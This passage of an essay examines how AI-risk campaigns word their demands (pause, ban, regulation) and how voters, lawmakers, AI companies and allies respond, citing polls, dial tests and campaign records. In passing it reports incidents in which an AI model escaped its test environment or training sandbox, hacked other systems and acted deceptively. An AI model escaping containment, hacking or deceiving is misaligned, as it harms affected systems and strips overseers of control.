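The "ban" on AI in these questions was also temporary. Under the full wording, given in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proves them safe. This is very close to what PauseAI asks for. The institute calls the option "an outright ban" in its charts but acknowledges in its text that it was "explicitly temporary". So the 66-to-21 result measures support for a pause that the pollster called a ban. Nobody knows how the same policy would have done under the name "pause", and the institute did not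 test a permanent ban.

The standards were easy to like as described. Voters were told that companies would have to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including AI "evading human control". Anyone who believed this had little reason to want a ban. MIRI and PauseAI deny that anyone knows how to build such guardrails, and in a fairer test voters would have learned that experts disagree about this.

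The survey also included a statement close to Clare's proposal that used neither label. In all, 82% agreed that AI companies should hold off building smarter-than-human systems until they can show that they control them, with almost no difference between the parties. This is closer in substance to the "ban", which lost, than to the winning standards, which would let companies keep building. But it covers only smarter-than-human systems, a higher threshold than the ban's. It was also an agree-or-disagree statement with no opposing argument, and people tend to agree with those. An "off switch" for the most powerful systems got 86%.

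Clare was right that people prefer regulation to a pause. Regulation had more support in all three surveys that asked about both. But the regulation that voters chose in 2026 lacked the rule that would have made Clare's version strict, which is that companies may not proceed without proof of safety.

FLI and the AI Policy Institute both have a stake in their survey results. FLI published its survey in the same month as its call to prohibit superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it also argues for government action on AI risk. FLI found 64% support for a pause, close to Verasight's 67%, so there is little sign that FLI inflated support. I worry more about sponsors' control over which options respondents can choose from.

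### Messages that change minds

In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women were in separate groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the first script, which argued that an AI catastrophe was plausible because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

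Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The groups no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

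Participants in the first round supported six specific measures, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives accepted such measures more readily than "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. This supports Elmore's complaint that "regulate" is too vague, but a campaign could fix that by naming the rules it wants, without switching to "pause".

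Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the second version admitted that the risks sound like science fiction and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. The incident may therefore explain only part of the improvement. The focus groups also did not use random assignment, and Engagious did not report testing "pause" or "ban".

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the name of the same policy. The closest, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), randomly varied whether governments or technology firms would write a regulation, whether it would be national or international, and whether its purpose was safety or innovation. Participants chose between two proposals, but every proposal was a regulation.

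The survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowdowns and bans on the same seven-point scale, but the slowdown questions were about public campaigns and government regulation, while the ban questions were about smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient machines. Any difference in support could therefore come from the policies rather than the wording. A better experiment would describe one policy, such as a halt until research proves new systems safe, and change only whether the question calls it a pause, a ban or a regulation.

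### What lawmakers will put their names to

A lawmaker also has to consider who else supports a demand. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht renewed the "bad politics" argument in 2026, just after Sanders introduced the data centre moratorium. Leicht argued that a pause appeals to populists on the left and right, such as Sanders and Hawley, and that the moderates whose votes a bill needs are wary of anything those two agree on. Moderates can even gain by condemning a pause, because doing so is an easy way to show that their own AI bills are not hostile to growth. Leicht noted that the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the moratorium within hours.

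*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* responds that people propose a pause because they consider milder measures like Leicht's inadequate. Those measures may be inadequate, but that doesn't show where campaigners would find the votes they lack for a pause.

ControlAI has tested a milder request on many UK parliamentarians. It began approaching them in December 2024, with about three staff and no contacts, and had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", but it asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which it says the government had already promised. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for "regulate" rather than "ban", though ControlAI is open about wanting a prohibition, a demand Miotti repeated in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back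 call for regulations on advanced AI*.

In a 2026 assessment on the EA Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in the UK and placed it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. They counted more than 160 meetings and said nearly half the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They declared this conflict of interest and recommended that donors give ControlAI more money.

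The campaigns' ranking depends on which parliamentarians one counts. ControlAI signed up about 94 parliamentarians a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But 32 of ControlAI's 125 supporters sit in the devolved legislatures, and about half of the rest are in the House of Lords. That leaves roughly 46 MPs in 16 months, or about 35 a year, the same rate at which Zero Hour signed up MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 in about a year.

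The assessors fairly point out that both of those campaigns started with a familiar issue, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence. They also rate ControlAI's request as demanding, which seems generous, because the statement names no bill and a member of the governing party who signed it would only be asking the government to keep its promise. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored a more specific proposal, an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

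ControlAI has since begun asking lawmakers for a ban. Its *Campaign Statement* for German lawmakers calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. In the UK, it drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI and restrict its precursors, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Even so, the number of the 125 signatories who publicly support it would be a good measure of how many lawmakers willing to sign for regulation will also sign for a ban.

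## How the demands affect AI companies, moderate campaigners and allies

AI companies, other campaigners and possible allies react to a campaign's wording, as voters and lawmakers do. A company that dislikes a demand may stop cooperating with anyone who worries about AI risk. A group that asks for a lot may make milder campaigners look reasonable, or it may discredit them. Possible allies may stay away because of a single word in the demand.

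### Whether strong demands alienate the companies

In the 2023 debate, Rohin Shah wanted a conditional pause but opposed building public pressure for one. Shah thought the best alignment research happened inside the leading companies and that public pressure would distort it. The research is hard to explain, so outsiders often can't tell good work from work that just sounds good. A company that needs to please them will do more of what sounds good, and at the extreme could replace its safety teams with compliance and public relations departments. Similarly, if the public turned against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models to behave as people want, lawmakers might regulate it so heavily that companies switched to AI systems that improve themselves. Shah expected that to be much worse for safety.

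Holly Elmore drew on her years in animal advocacy to answer the worry that companies would refuse to deal with anyone in AI safety if some campaigners were hostile to them. The Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with food companies and also protests against them, while the more radical Direct Action Everywhere might break into a farm at night and film the animals. A company facing both groups has more reason to sign an agreement with the Humane League. The Good Food Institute could also celebrate the meat producer Tyson's investment in a lab-grown meat start-up while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson.

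The comparison is imperfect because AI companies employ many of the leading alignment researchers, while few leading animal advocates work for meat producers. AI campaigners therefore have more cooperation to lose. But Elmore also made the checkable prediction that, with enough outside pressure, companies might be "begging" ARC, which then included METR, to evaluate their models.

No leading company paused after FLI's March 2023 letter. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and Dario Amodei treated a moratorium as an extreme position. Both men stayed in contact with people who worried about extinction. TIME reported that in May they and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but made no specific demand.

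By June 2026, Anthropic was using the word "pause" itself. Its post *When AI builds itself* warned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the post said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI. CNN then asked co-founder Jack Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause. He said the company would keep building, but compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said people might one day want the brake.

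People interpreted this very differently. ControlAI quoted only the part about continuing to build, as evidence that Anthropic was telling every audience what it wanted to hear. CNN wrongly stated in the headline of its report, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026), that Anthropic had called for a "global freeze". Two weeks later, in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark imagined a future in which people kept AI's benefits for biology and medicine and took "a pause on AI research" to absorb the social changes.

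In most of their later statements, the companies avoid the word "pause". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI wanted an international body that could slow development "when needed". In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

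OpenAI has twice temporarily paused some of its own work because of what its models had done or might be able to do. After the two-week pause it disclosed in August, it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September because an AI agent had escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

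On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin noted that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

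They suggested perplexity as the measure. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models score lower, so each limit would be a minimum score, and labs would not train a model below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. This is in effect a conditional pause, though the trigger is general ability rather than a test for a particular danger.

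Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but warned that loss covers only the first stage of training. It misses the later gains from reinforcement learning, so a lab could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. Shah's worry about work that only looks good applies here too, except that the companies would choose the measure.

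The word "pause" no longer sounds extreme when it describes something the world may need one day. Company leaders use it in interviews, and OpenAI uses it for its own temporary halts. But no leading company supports the immediate, industry-wide pause that PauseAI wants.

### Why this does not show that campaigning worked

Company leaders say the technology changed their minds about slowing down. Amodei said he changed his because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to be worth studying. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also traced the shift to the companies' disclosures between April and July. Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was the first security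 breach he had felt "viscerally".

In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable by demanding extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

Chief executives have little reason to credit people who protest outside their offices, so these accounts don't rule out an effect. The executives also have commercial reasons to want a slowdown that binds everyone, because a lab that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the companies were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Campaigners may well have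 made the idea familiar, and Amodei's essay links to the FLI letter. But every leading company faced the same campaigns and the same incidents, which makes it very hard to separate the effects of the campaigns from those of the incidents.

The claim that strong demands drive companies away is easier to reject, because companies kept talking to moderates through more than three years of calls for a pause or a ban. Elmore's prediction even nearly came true. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, though he justified this by the need to verify safety promises, not by public pressure.

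The evidence for Shah's argument is mixed. Anthropic got headlines about a freeze for a post that committed it only to organising discussions and publishing the results. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has questioned how quickly OpenAI resumed training after the Hugging Face attack. But embedded evaluators and a costly halt to training are more than public relations. Shah's fear that compliance staff would replace safety teams has not obviously come true, though outsiders would struggle to notice a gradual decline in research quality.

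### Radical demands and radical tactics

A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its extreme wing. The extreme wing may increase that support by making the moderates look sensible by comparison, or reduce it by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description never changed, and about a second group. The researchers varied whether the second group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical tactics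 increased support for the moderate group, which seemed less radical by contrast and easier to identify with. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

This counts against the idea that demanding a ban makes a pause look moderate. If the result carries over to AI, StopAI's blockades may help ControlAI or PauseAI, but StopAI's demand for a permanent ban does not. However, the experiments measured reactions to a short text, while Elmore claims that calling for a pause makes room for other regulation over years.

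In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its members used radical tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six, people also became less supportive of the cause itself. A blockade could therefore win sympathy for a moderate AI safety group and still lower support for restricting AI.

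The best-known evidence from a real campaign concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas projects. In November 2022, the group disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Markus Ostarek and colleagues, 2024) uses YouGov surveys of 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

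The increase is small, and the study had no comparison group of people who missed the protests. A United Nations climate summit was also in the news that week and could have contributed to the increase. Friends of the Earth also opposed new oil and gas projects, so the two organisations differed mainly in their tactics, and the study provides little evidence about the effect of radical demands.

AI risk groups combine demands and tactics in different ways. ControlAI wants a prohibition but focuses on lobbying and organises no demonstrations, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. PauseAI asks for less and holds small, legal protests. StopAI makes the strongest demand and uses civil disobedience. PauseAI says StopAI's founders started the group in 2024 because PauseAI would not let them break the law. In February 2025 police arrested three StopAI protesters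 who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

In November 2025, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after StopAI warned that one of its founders might be a danger to AI company staff. The group alleged that he had renounced non-violence and assaulted another member. Morgan (2026) reported that StopAI had expelled him, that he had since gone missing, and that members knew of no specific threat. An adviser to the group blamed apocalyptic messaging and asked people to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. However, one case involving a person in distress is weak evidence that extreme messages can lead to extreme tactics.

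Other groups quickly distanced themselves. PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded", though Transformer reported that PauseAI had organised a protest with the same man the year before. Earlier in 2025, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with its new director of public engagement after learning that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. Moderates evidently don't expect to benefit from this kind of contrast. The experiments give them little reason to, because the experiments measured survey responses, not whether officials would keep meeting campaigners after an attack.

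A moderate group can gain from the contrast with radicals only if people can tell them apart. PauseAI had this problem in June 2026, when its funding appeal described PauseAI US as a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. A critic replied that nobody could judge one without the other. The critic accused Elmore, who leads the US group, of repeated personal attacks on people in AI safety who deal with Anthropic, and said that both organisations had refused to condemn the attacks. A PauseAI US employee defended telling people that it is wrong to work for AI companies. Another reader, who was considering a donation, found much of Elmore's writing appealing.

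One commenter pointed out that no disclaimer would stop people from associating two groups called PauseAI, and that each would be credited and blamed for the other's actions unless one changed its name. The quarrel was about how PauseAI US treats people who might otherwise be allies, not about illegal tactics or the demand, which the two groups share.

### Who joins, and for what reason

FLI's 2023 letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four published a statement against the letter. They argued that it drew attention to imaginary powerful minds and away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data, producing huge amounts of synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training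 data and make clear which content is machine-made. They also agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking. They objected mostly to the reasons given for a pause, so replacing "pause" with "ban" or "regulate" would not have answered their objection.

Some researchers who doubt the risk object to the demand itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued against the six-month pause in an online discussion in April 2023. LeCun accepted regulation of products but saw no point in slowing research. When the argument resumed in 2026 over recursive self-improvement, Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. People who share LeCun's view could support narrow rules for products, but not a halt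 to training, whatever campaigners call it.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, are even further from agreeing with advocates. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths that the technology would have prevented. This objection applies to "slow down" as much as to "pause". Amodei takes the concern seriously, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

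The wording matters more among people who already accept the risk. The heads of three leading labs did not sign the March 2023 letter but did sign the May statement, which shared the concern but left out the demand. The texts were only two months apart, so a change in the technology is unlikely to explain the difference. Senior people also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that executives of competing companies had signed together. Still, only a small minority of staff signed even this mild request. A count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* put the share at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

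Outside the companies, strong words have not prevented broad alliances. Coalitions formed behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026 and the "Freeze AI Now" walkout that October, and "freeze" is at least as strong as "pause". StopAI has tried to widen its appeal without softening its demand. It used to carry a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", but under a new leader it began talking about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses as well as extinction. One of its organisers told Morgan that the group didn't want its message "to be all doom".

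Campaigning for a pause on broader grounds than extinction changes who joins. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. In London, a researcher who attended a large joint march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. PauseAI later claimed that people who came because of present-day harms had "converged" on a pause at the assembly after the march. The researcher, who was there, saw no convergence and said that each table had listed its worries and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march began.

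Some critics fear that more skilled political actors will take over such a mass movement. In one version, AI companies set up a self-regulation body, get it a say over which research is allowed, and use it to block their rivals while continuing their own work. PauseAI campaigners have discussed this risk, drawing on experience of corporate greenwashing. The companies' recent proposals make this risk less hypothetical, because the labs that would be subject to the limits are also suggesting how to measure them.

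A coalition can agree to halt AI without agreeing on why, but the reasons matter when someone proposes to resume development. People who joined over jobs may be satisfied by a law that protects workers, even if nobody has learned to control the systems, while those who joined over extinction may accept a proof of safety that does nothing for workers.
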